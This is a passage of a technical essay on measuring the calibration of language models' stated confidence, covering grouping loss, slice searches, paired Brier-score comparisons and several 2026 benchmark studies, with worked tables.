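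The evidence for discrimination is much more concentrated. Five of the nine solutions came from two families of related problems. Two were on magnetic Cheeger constants, with forecasts of 0.70 and 0.80, and three were on W-congruences, with forecasts of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60. The next table recalculates the results without them, using each distinct forecast as a group.

| | All problems | Without the two families |
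|---|---|---|
| Problems | 87 | 82 |
| Solved | 9 | 4 |
| AUROC | 0.714 | 0.590 |
| Discrimination | 0.0124 | 0.0044 |
| Average discrimination with shuffled outcomes | 0.0097 | 0.0052 |

Without the two families, discrimination is slightly below what random outcomes would produce on average. This test is harsh because the model solved all five problems in the families, so removing them removes only successes. Counting each family as one problem, with its average forecast, gives an AUROC of 0.678. This figure seems fairer, but it rests on only six successes.

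The problems can also be split by how well known they are. Among the 92 that were open when the model made its forecasts, it solved 8 of the 46 lesser-known problems and 1 of the 46 better-known ones. Its average forecasts were much closer, at 0.65 for the lesser-known half and 0.58 for the better-known half. Without the two families, the counts are 3 of 41 and 1 of 46, so the difference could easily be chance. If the difference were real, the same forecast would imply a different chance of success for obscure problems than for well-known ones.

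### Grouping loss

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.7 to two equally large groups of questions, and is right on 90% of the first and 50% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal and its miscalibration is zero. But the confidence is 20 points too low for one group and 20 points too high for the other. The grouping loss is

$$\tfrac12(0.7-0.9)^2+\tfrac12(0.7-0.5)^2=0.04.$$

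The Brier score is 0.21. If every question within a group has the same chance of success, 0.17 of that is randomness that no forecaster could remove.

In general, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show for the Brier score, grouping loss is the average variance of the true chances among items with the same confidence. Nobody observes those chances, but an evaluator can estimate part of the loss by *slicing*, which means dividing the items by something other than confidence, such as topic, difficulty or language. If a share $w_{kg}$ of the answers has confidence $c_k$ and falls in slice $g$, the part that the slices reveal is

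$$\sum_k\sum_g w_{kg}\,(\bar y_{kg}-\bar y_k)^2 ,$$

where $\bar y_{kg}$ is the accuracy in that slice at that confidence and $\bar y_k$ is the accuracy of all answers at that confidence. With unlimited data this is a lower bound, because items within a slice can still differ. In the example, slicing by group would reveal the full 0.04. Slicing by question length would reveal nothing if short and long questions contained the same mix of the two groups.

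In a finite sample the estimate is too high, as *Beyond calibration* (2022) proves. If each of 100 answers at confidence 0.7 has a 70% chance of being right, the true loss is zero. Splitting the answers into two equal slices gives an average estimate of 0.002, but splitting them into 20 slices of five gives 0.040, as much as the real loss in the example above. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) introduces estimators that need less data.

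Any definition of calibration error includes a choice of how to partition the data. *Beyond Probability Partitions* (Yang, Zhan and Gan) argues that this choice is the main difference between calibration measures. ECE partitions the data by confidence alone, so it cannot detect errors that cancel out among items with the same confidence.

A language model's answers about birth dates show this kind of cancellation. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B when about 5,000 people were born and measured its confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. Overall, confidence was close to accuracy. But calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people, and it was better for famous people than for obscure ones.

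Chen and colleagues also fitted a decision tree to the model's internal representation of each question, which let them find groups without relying on labels such as nationality. The grouping loss they found this way was less than 2% of the Brier score. A small average loss can still include serious errors for a minority. If the model's confidence is 20 points too high on 5% of questions, this adds only 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002 to the mean squared error. Evaluators should therefore report the gap for each important group as well as the average loss.

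### Comparing languages at the same difficulty

Slices often differ in difficulty as well as in the property that defines them, which makes them hard to compare. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) examines this problem with a multiple-choice test in English and 16 African languages. Each language has 500 questions, professionally translated from MMLU. The main analysis uses token-level confidence from seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

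Average AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, but the models were also half as accurate in the African languages. The confidence signal might be worse in those languages, or the questions might be harder for the models. Randomly discarding correct English answers until the accuracies matched left the AUROC gap at 0.22, because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of correct answers.

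Grimbly then changed which English questions the comparison used. In the table below, a question's difficulty for each model is the rate at which the other models got the English version wrong.

| English questions used | African minus English AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 | −0.233 to −0.198 |
| Hardest questions only, until accuracy matches | +0.024 | 0.000 to 0.056 |
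| All questions, with more weight on hard ones until accuracy matches | −0.048 | −0.079 to −0.003 |
| Questions compared within tenths of equal difficulty | −0.157 | −0.173 to −0.137 |

Matching accuracy nearly eliminates the gap, because confidence in English also separates right from wrong answers poorly on hard questions. AUROC was only 0.54 on the hardest tenth of English questions, as ranked by a separate difficulty score from 5,226 other models. ECE in the African languages was 0.19 higher than on all English questions, but 0.09 lower than on the hardest ones, many of which the models answered confidently and wrongly.

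Comparing questions of equal English difficulty leaves 54% to 91% of the gap, depending on the difficulty score and the weights. This comparison isn't conclusive either, because accuracy was still lower in the African languages at almost every level of English difficulty. A question's accuracy in English also correlated only weakly with its accuracy in the African languages (0.35). The evidence therefore shows that confidence is less useful for ranking answers in these languages, but not why. An evaluator who reported only the accuracy-matched comparison would miss a large practical difference.

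### False finds when searching for slices

An evaluator who checks enough slices will find some that look miscalibrated. Suppose a model is calibrated in every slice, always states 0.7, and answers 50 questions in each of 40 separate slices. By chance, its accuracy will differ significantly from 0.7 at the 5% level in about two slices. The largest gap will typically be about 15 percentage points, which an evaluator could easily mistake for a real weakness in that slice.

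Automated searches examine far more possibilities. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained a small network to rearrange a model's internal representations of questions so that questions with similar calibration errors were close together. For each question, they averaged $y-p$ over its neighbours in the training data. They assigned the question to an overconfident slice if this average was below −0.05 and to an underconfident slice if it was above 0.05.

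They applied this to 12 base models on four datasets, two on general knowledge, one on medicine and one on human preferences between two chatbot replies. Using a smoothed version of ECE, they subtracted the calibration error for the whole test set from the error for the worse slice. The difference was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, and in those 18 the worse slice held 41% of the test questions on average. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, the difference was 0.124 (95% interval 0.113 to 0.136).

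Some slices were much smaller. One of the largest differences, 0.110, came from Gemma-3-1B on a harder version of MMLU, in a slice with 0.7% of the test questions. That dataset has about 12,000 questions, and a tenth were used for testing, so the slice had about eight.

To measure how much the search could find by chance, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the labels in the training and validation data and reran the whole procedure 20 times for each of six combinations. They kept the real labels for the test questions.

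| Model and dataset | Difference with real labels | Average difference with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B, preferences | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| Ministral-3-3B, preferences | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, preferences | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-8B, preferences | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, medicine | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real difference was larger every time, which is good evidence that these models have hidden areas of miscalibration. However, for the two Qwen models, shuffling the labels still produced a difference nearly half as large. This could be noise. It could also happen because shuffling labels doesn't change the stated confidence, so questions with high confidence still look overconfident in the training data. The search can then separate questions by confidence, which an ordinary reliability diagram already does.

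With a small test set, listing a few slices before looking at the outcomes is simpler and works better than searching for them. The evaluator treats any other slice as a lead to check on new questions. A search requires one set of questions for choosing slices and another for measuring them. If the evaluator also runs a permutation test, the whole search has to be repeated for each shuffle, because testing only the final slice ignores the others that the search rejected.

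### Paired differences on prediction-market questions

Item-level losses also make comparisons between models more precise. When two models forecast the same events, the evaluator can subtract one model's loss from the other's on each event and average the differences. Some events produce large losses for every model, and subtracting removes much of that shared variation.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, did this with 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Four Claude models and two Qwen2.5 models saw only the question and gave a probability that the event would happen. The outcome was whether the event happened, so it was the same for every model. The results below cover about 1,500 questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025. A positive difference means the second model did worse.

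| Comparison | Change in Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | +0.004 | −0.004 to +0.011 |
| Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 | +0.009 | +0.001 to +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-32B | −0.024 | −0.035 to −0.014 |

Only the larger Qwen model was a clear improvement. In the Opus comparison, the two models had Brier scores of 0.183 and 0.192, each with an interval of about ±0.01. If the scores were treated as independent, the difference of 0.009 would have an interval of about ±0.015, which includes zero. Pairing narrows the interval to about ±0.008, which excludes zero. This is about what we would expect, because squared errors had an average correlation of 0.75 between Claude models, which halves the standard error of a difference. Even so, the result is only just significant and is one of five comparisons in the paper.

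Sonnet 4.6's training data ran until January 2026, so 480 of its roughly 1,150 questions in this set resolved before its cutoff. Any information about those outcomes in its training data should have helped it, yet it did no better than the older Sonnet.

Raw Brier scores varied much more between categories than between Claude models, which led Li and colleagues to conclude that category matters far more than the choice of model. Opus 4.1's score ranged from 0.102 on geopolitics to 0.205 on sports, excluding categories with fewer than 20 questions. But some categories may have more predictable outcomes, as the patients of Yates's Diagnostician A did. Comparing skill between categories would require the base rate in each, which the paper doesn't give.

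The category table can also show which categories account for the decline from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6. Multiplying each category's change in Brier score by its number of questions gives that category's contribution to the total change.

| Category | Questions | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Share of the total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 30% |
| Politics | 64 | 0.179 | 0.219 | 18% |
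| Finance | 14 | 0.101 | 0.218 | 11% |
| All others | 1,390 | 0.186 | 0.190 | 40% |

These three categories contain 7% of the questions but account for about 60% of the decline, so I would start by reading the 34 geopolitics questions. This isn't yet proof of a weakness in geopolitics, because I'd be choosing the category after seeing the results.

### Comparing models with people on each question

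A high loss may mean that a question is hard for everyone, and human answers can help to check this. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) presents 243 trivia questions, each a series of increasingly easy clues. In live matches, 17 teams of experienced players competed against GPT-4, GPT-4o, Mistral-7B or one another. A team could interrupt the clues to answer, so the timing of its answers reflects its confidence.

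People were better at knowing when to answer. In a separate survey of fifteen players, those who had the right answer were more than 50% likely to interrupt on most questions, while the models stayed below 45%. The models were also usually more likely to interrupt with a wrong answer. Part of this difference may come from the confidence thresholds, which the researchers set for each model using older and easier questions.

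For each question, Sung and colleagues also calculate a score from the model's confidence at every clue. Confidence counts in the model's favour when its answer is right and against it when the answer is wrong, with more weight on clues where few people have answered correctly. The score is useful for choosing which questions to read, but it is not proper. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating confidence $c$ scores $0.7c-0.3c=0.4c$ on average, so stating 1 gives the best average score. With token-level confidence, Llama-3.1-8B had the best Brier score of six models (0.302) but ranked fourth on this measure.

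Reading the questions was more informative. Models did best when the clues contained distinctive names, such as a protein linked to telomeres or a neighbourhood of Brooklyn. They did worst when several answers seemed plausible, or when a clue described a work without naming it. One question, whose answer was Alice Walker, mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while human players answered correctly.

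The size of the models' errors on these questions doesn't carry over to ordinary questions, because the question writers saw GPT-3.5's guesses and confidence as they worked. Their instructions also encouraged clues that led it to confident wrong answers.

### How to read the worst items

A practical review starts with the 20 or 30 highest-loss items. For each, the reviewer should read the full question, the raw reply and the reference answer, then consider four explanations in this order.

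1. **Wrong label.** The reviewer checks the answer against a reliable source without relying on the answer key, since grading errors collect among confident answers marked wrong. If the label is wrong, the reviewer corrects it and recalculates the score. Known errors can also be removed as a test of the conclusion. Grimbly did this with MMLU questions that an earlier audit had flagged, and the gap between English and African languages remained about 0.2 or more.

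2. **Ambiguous question.** The reviewer asks whether a careful expert could defend the model's answer. Two of the conjectures in Khaitan and colleagues' study had this problem. One left out the requirement that a generalized surface have whole-number multiplicities, and the model's counterexample used fractional ones. Among the 92 problems open at the time of the forecasts, AUROC is 0.660 if both answers count as solutions and 0.718 if neither does. The reviewer should exclude such items or fix the question and run it again, and report the score both ways.

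3. **Shared misconception.** If the label and the question are sound, the reviewer looks at what other models answered. The same wrong answer from several models suggests a common error in their training data, or a clue that misleads all of them. Models from one developer are weak evidence of this, because their errors are so similar. In Li and colleagues' study the average correlation of squared errors was 0.75 between Claude models and 0.53 between Claude and Qwen models. Agreement on a wrong answer is also a good reason to check the label again.

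4. **True overconfidence.** What remains are clear questions that the model got wrong with high confidence. The reply may reveal a pattern. For the catenoid problem with a forecast of 0.85, the model reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities but could not prove them. Khaitan and colleagues describe mistaking a plausible reduction for a full proof as a recurring failure.

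A calibrated model should be wrong on 10% of the answers to which it gives 0.9, so one confident error doesn't establish overconfidence. The reviewer needs to compare the number of errors with the number that the stated confidences imply. For the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 0.75 or more, the forecasts implied about 3.5 failures, but 13 failed.

The reviewer should also read a random sample of the other items. Correcting labels only among the worst items almost always improves the model's score, because label errors that favour the model stay in the data. One of the two faulty conjectures had a forecast of 0.65 and was counted as solved. Its Brier loss was only 0.12, so a review of the worst items would have missed it.

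## Diagnosing overconfidence in stated confidence

A common check for overconfidence is to subtract a model's accuracy from its average stated confidence. A positive gap shows that stated confidence is too high on average on that test. It doesn't show whether the confidence values still help to find errors, or whether the gap would change in size or sign on easier questions. Decomposing a proper score and comparing tests of different difficulty can help answer these questions.

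| Pattern in the confidence | Miscalibration | Discrimination | When the questions get harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high but informative | High | Fair to good | The gap usually grows |
| Close to the overall accuracy | Low | Poor | The match can disappear |
| Almost constant | Depends on the test | Poor | Underconfidence turns into overconfidence |

These patterns can overlap. A model that always states 0.8 looks calibrated on a test where it gets 80% right, and its fault appears only when the evaluator adds a harder or easier test.

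### Confidence that is too high but informative

The forecasts on open conjectures are an extreme case of inflated confidence, though the evidence that they ranked the problems is weak. A much broader study found the same combination of inflated confidence and ranking ability on ordinary tasks. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 models to complete 38 tasks in areas such as coding, mathematics and translation. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other qualities such as how much effort the task took and how pleasant it was.

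Averaged over the models, confidence had reasonable discrimination but was much more miscalibrated than the effort ratings. On the standard tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank as models got larger. On the hard tasks, where the six main models were right only 27% to 52% of the time, confidence remained much further from accuracy than effort did, even for large models.

The effort ratings also had better discrimination than confidence, so their advantage didn't come only from a lower average. The miscalibration figures need some caution because Bhattacharyya and colleagues had to convert ratings into probabilities, and a confidence rating of 8 out of 10 isn't necessarily equivalent to a stated 80% chance of being right.

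*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (September 2026) avoids that problem by using a numerical scale from 1 to 100 for verbalized confidence. It tests two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of factual questions, and compares their verbalized confidence with the output of a probe that reads their internal activations just before they write an answer. The researchers trained the probe on about 10,000 graded answers to TriviaQA questions and applied it unchanged to the other three sets.

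| Model and questions | Accuracy | Verbalized: Brier | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Probe: Brier | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 73% | 0.184 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3, EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.455 | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3, NQ-open | 44% | 0.416 | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.177 | 0.009 | 0.077 |
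| Qwen3, SimpleQA | 7% | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 66% | 0.263 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.112 |
| Ministral, EntityQuestions | 21% | 0.564 | 0.413 | 0.016 | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.075 |
| Ministral, NQ-open | 37% | 0.490 | 0.268 | 0.013 | 0.188 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Ministral, SimpleQA | 6% | 0.671 | 0.612 | 0.000 | 0.116 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Qwen3's verbalized confidence is too high but informative on TriviaQA and EntityQuestions, where its discrimination is 30% and 19% of the maximum. On SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions, its confidence carries almost no information about which answers are correct. Miscalibration makes up about 90% of Qwen3's Brier score there, but correcting it would mean giving nearly every answer a confidence of about 0.07. Ministral's confidence has little discrimination on any of the four sets, at most 9%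 of the maximum.

The probe was trained on labelled data, while the verbalized confidence had no such training. Recalibrating Qwen3's verbalized confidence with isotonic regression on TriviaQA makes the comparison fairer. Its Brier score falls from 0.184 to 0.128, still well above the probe's 0.081. On this set, a little over half of the original difference came from the scale of the stated numbers, and the rest from information that the verbalized confidence lacked. Researchers have also tried to fix the problem by training models to state the probe's estimates.

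Token-level confidence, the average probability of the answer's tokens, had worse total scores than either. The researchers did not decompose these scores.

| TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, token-level | 0.251 | 0.636 | 0.253 |
| Qwen3, verbalized | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3, probe | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.081 |
| Ministral, token-level | 0.302 | 0.569 | 0.306 |
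| Ministral, verbalized | 0.247 | 0.669 | 0.263 |
| Ministral, probe | 0.023 | 0.917 | 0.105 |

Qwen3 got 27.1% of these questions wrong, so a confidence of 1 on every answer would have given it an ECE and a Brier score of 0.271. Its token-level scores are close to that, likely because a reasoning model reaches an answer before it writes the final version, which makes the final tokens easy to predict whether or not the answer is correct. This fits Kim and Kang's finding that the text before an answer strongly affects the answer's token probabilities.

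Missing replies don't explain the verbalized results. Qwen3 gave a usable confidence for only 72% of its NQ-open answers, but restricting the comparison to questions with enough usable scores from every method lowered its ECE only from 0.436 to 0.423.

The probe mostly identifies which questions the model can answer, and it is much weaker at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. AUROC within a question was 0.650 for Qwen3 and 0.637 for Ministral. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from 32 Qwen3 samples per TriviaQA question gave 77.8% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 87.9% of the questions.

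The probe also doesn't detect errors that the model makes consistently. The researchers asked Qwen3 each multiple-choice question with the options in four different orders. When it chose the same wrong answer every time, average confidence from every source stayed high, between 0.65 and 0.89.

### Confidence near the overall accuracy

Low miscalibration can result from where the numbers happen to cluster. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study, ratings of a task's pleasantness had lower miscalibration than confidence because they stayed closer to the average, although they were of little use for predicting errors. In a similar case from the forum post *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, GPT-4o had the best calibration by ECE because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy.

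The most detailed example is *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, which audits five small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using hypotheses and pass marks fixed in advance. Its pooled results cover different questions for each confidence signal. A second analysis uses only the 842 test questions with all three signals, on which the models were right 28% of the time.

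| Signal | ECE | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Sampling agreement has twice the ECE of verbalized confidence but also twice the discrimination. The extra miscalibration worsens its Brier score by 0.006 and the extra discrimination improves it by 0.032, so its Brier score is better overall. It takes about ten times as much computation because it needs ten samples per question.

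These signals had already been recalibrated separately for each combination of model and question set. The low ECE of verbalized confidence is therefore mostly a result of that recalibration and doesn't show that the models' original stated confidence was accurate. In nine of the ten combinations, recalibrated verbalized confidence never rose above 0.50. An operator using a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected every answer in those nine.

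Recalibrating each question set separately also affects the discrimination figures. Even if confidence carried no information within any set, recalibration would assign every answer in a set that set's accuracy, so pooling easy and hard sets would still produce some discrimination. In the audit, the correlation between verbalized confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 to 0.83 after recalibration, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences in difficulty between sets. These differences probably also explain some of the 0.032 discrimination for verbalized confidence, and may explain part of the discrimination for the other two signals.

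The threshold of 0.5 also made the models misleadingly appear to hedge too much. Recalibration had kept verbalized confidence below the threshold, so it hardly ever counted as high. This produced 90 cases of low verbalized confidence and high sampling agreement, and only 9 of the reverse. The average difference between the two signals was close to zero.

The audit used three formats. In one, the model gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and before recalibration 87% of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. In another, it chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to probabilities to get the verbalized confidence in the table above. In the third, it could answer or pass, scoring 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

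| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and decision to answer | −0.069 |
| Label and decision to answer | 0.247 |

The researchers had required a correlation of at least 0.60 before treating the formats as measures of the same thing. Part of the shortfall may come from the number format, because nearly all of its replies were 90 or more, and such a narrow range can lower the correlation. It is harder to explain why the models passed on 26.8% of the questions to which they had given a confidence of at least 90. With chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-2(1-p)=3p-2$ points on average, so a model should answer whenever $p$ is above two thirds. Either the stated confidence or the decision to pass, or both, must be a poor guide to the model's chance of being right.

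Small Qwen2.5 models are much less capable than current ones, and the matched questions come from only 10 of the audit's 30 combinations of model and question set. The result is best read as a warning about relying on ECE alone.

### Confidence that hardly responds to difficulty

People tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, because their confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that the confidence of Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o changed even less with difficulty than people's did.

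Newer models behave similarly when asked for recommendations. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) gave four models the 30 most recent choices of each of about 300 users and asked for ten more recommendations. He ran this test separately for films, local businesses and toys. He counted a recommendation as correct if it existed in the relevant catalogue, whether or not the user would have liked it.

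Across the twelve combinations of model and catalogue, average confidence stayed between 67 and 86, while the share of titles that existed ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. All four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys. For local businesses, three were underconfident and one was overconfident. Average confidence varied more between models than it did between catalogues for any one model.

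Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how pooling can hide this fault. Its average confidence over the three catalogues was 72.9.

| Catalogue | Titles that existed | Squared gap from a constant 0.729 |
|---|---|---|
| Films (MovieLens) | 98.8% | 0.067 |
| Local businesses (Yelp) | 85.6% | 0.016 |
| Toys (Amazon) | 49.4% | 0.055 |
| Average | 77.9% | 0.046 |

If the model had stated 0.729 every time, an evaluator who pooled the catalogues would find it only 5 points underconfident, with a miscalibration of 0.0025. But the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, measured within each catalogue and then averaged, is 0.046. The difference of 0.044 is grouping loss. The same problem appears within the toy catalogue for users with unusual tastes. Ravikumar compared users whose next item was popular with those whose next item was obscure, and found that the share of Mistral Large's titles that existed fell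 from 52.1% to 28.2%, while its confidence was nearly the same.

Confidence was also nearly useless for filtering. Ravikumar tried four thresholds for each of the twelve combinations. Filtering reduced the share of nonexistent titles by at most 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 of the 48 cases it left a list slightly worse than the original.

The prompt asked for confidence in a recommendation, which a model could reasonably take to mean how well the title suits the user, so there is good reason not to read all of this as miscalibration. Ravikumar reaches the same conclusion and describes the replies as quality ratings. When he rewrote the prompt to refer to the business catalogue, Llama 3.3 70B's confidence rose from 75.4 to 85.6 and its share of existing titles rose from 87.1% to 98.5%. Claude's confidence fell from 67.2 to 53.0, although its share of existing titles also rose, to 91.1%.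 This test can't isolate the effect of the wording, because naming the catalogue changed the recommendations as well as the confidence. The rewritten prompt also didn't produce calibrated confidence.

Deciding whether a title exists was also difficult, because a model may write "Se7en" for a film that the catalogue lists as "Seven". The study used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to match titles and checked its matches against 201 human judgments. Sonnet was wrong on 2% of the films but 22% of the toys. The errors on toys nearly cancelled out, leaving the measured share of existing titles about 1 point too low, which is too small an error to explain gaps of 24 to 43 points.

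A cleaner test would vary difficulty while keeping the question the same. In the LifeEval questions from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the model uses a person's age and sex to predict a range of ages, and it is correct if the person dies within that range. Difficulty depends on the person's age, because a range of a few years is more likely to be right for a 95-year-old, who has few possible years left, than for a 20-year-old.

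Life tables from the US Social Security Administration supply the true probabilities. If $q_i$ is the chance that someone alive at age $i$ dies before their next birthday, the chance that a person now aged $a$ dies at age $k$ is

$$q_k\prod_{i=a}^{k-1}(1-q_i).$$

Adding this up over the ages in the model's range gives the probability that its answer is correct. An evaluator can subtract that probability from the stated confidence for each question, with no bins and no chance error from individual outcomes. The evaluator would recognize a constant confidence by a gap that changes from positive to negative as the questions get easier.

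The two reasoning models in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* lower their confidence on harder questions, but not by nearly enough. If Qwen3 was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that calculation, its average confidence fell by 18 points, from about 0.91 on TriviaQA to 0.73 on SimpleQA, while its accuracy fell by 66 points. On MMLU, it stated a confidence of about 0.9 for nearly every answer, about as high as on TriviaQA, so its low ECE of 0.085 reflects easier questions.

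### Confidence Bench and the label "best-calibrated"

Results for the leading models depend heavily on the version and the test. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 private multiple-choice questions, divided equally among physical scenarios, exact arithmetic, particular words in well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

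The researchers call Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model because it had the lowest Brier score. But the Brier score also improves with accuracy and discrimination, so the lowest score doesn't establish the best calibration. The next table adds outcome uncertainty and the Brier skill score, both calculated from the published figures.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Outcome uncertainty | Skill score | ECE |
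|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.22 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 | 0.198 |
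| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini answered more questions correctly, while Claude's stated confidence was more useful. GPT-5 has a marginally lower ECE than Claude Opus 4.6, and the volunteer has a lower ECE than both. None of these ECE differences means much with 200 questions, because even a perfectly calibrated model with a similar spread of confidence would have an ECE of around 0.05 by chance.

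Claude Opus 4.5 had a much better Brier score than Opus 4.1, although its ECE was slightly worse. About 70% of the 0.042 improvement came from a 0.030 drop in outcome uncertainty as accuracy rose. A reader who took the Brier score as a measure of calibration would wrongly conclude that calibration had improved.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also compare every model with a score of 0.1875, which is what someone would average by guessing among four options and stating 25% each time. Five models did worse. That benchmark is too strict for a model that gets about 60% or 70% of the questions right, because its outcome uncertainty is higher than a guesser's. Compared with stating their own overall accuracy every time, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did clearly worse, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was about level.

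The models also erred in different directions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four groups of questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical scenarios and words from books, but slightly underconfident about the unknowable facts. On those facts, the better models often stated 25%, which the prompt gave as an example of guessing, but were right considerably more often than that. The researchers prefer this error to overconfidence, but it would still lead an automated system to discard usable answers.

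### Agents searching through documents

Longer tasks produced more overconfidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models a folder of invented financial documents and tools for searching it. The models answered 41 questions, many of which required linking facts from several files, and stated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with those documents hidden among others.

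With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of 90 or more. Its average confidence was 98.5, and 82.9% of its answers were correct. The results below are for the folder with the extra documents. The decomposition uses the four confidence bands that Sánchez reports for each model and omits the few answers without a numerical confidence.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
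|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.7 | 78.9% | 0.044 | 0.016 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.2 | 80.5% | 0.017 | 0.032 |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.9 | 81.1% | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.1 | 74.0% | 0.032 | 0.081 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.8 | 72.8% | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 94.5 | 74.0% | 0.059 | 0.033 |

All six models were overconfident, by 8 to 21 points. Qwen3.8-Max is the clearest example of confidence that is too high but still informative. None of its 10 answers with confidence below 60 were correct, while 93% of its 76 answers at 90 or above were, so an operator could immediately use its confidence to rank answers. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 or above, so its confidence does little to distinguish among them.

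These estimates are rough because there are only 41 distinct questions. Confidence that carried no information would still produce a discrimination of about 0.004 if the three runs were independent, and about 0.012 if they always gave the same result. GPT-5.6 Sol's discrimination is only slightly above that range, while Qwen3.8-Max's is far above it.

The automatic grader made the models look more overconfident than they were. It marked some correct answers wrong because they used a different date format, an abbreviation such as "$8.4M", or a company's full name where the answer key had its ticker symbol. Sánchez also found that two of the 41 questions conflicted with their own source documents. Under the original grades, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%.

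Grading errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. At an average confidence of 98.5, it should have made about two errors in 123 answers with the clean folder. The grader counted 21, so about 19 of those would have to be grading mistakes for the model to be calibrated. Grading errors could more easily explain smaller gaps, including the 8-point gaps for Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3.

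### Detecting AI-generated portraits

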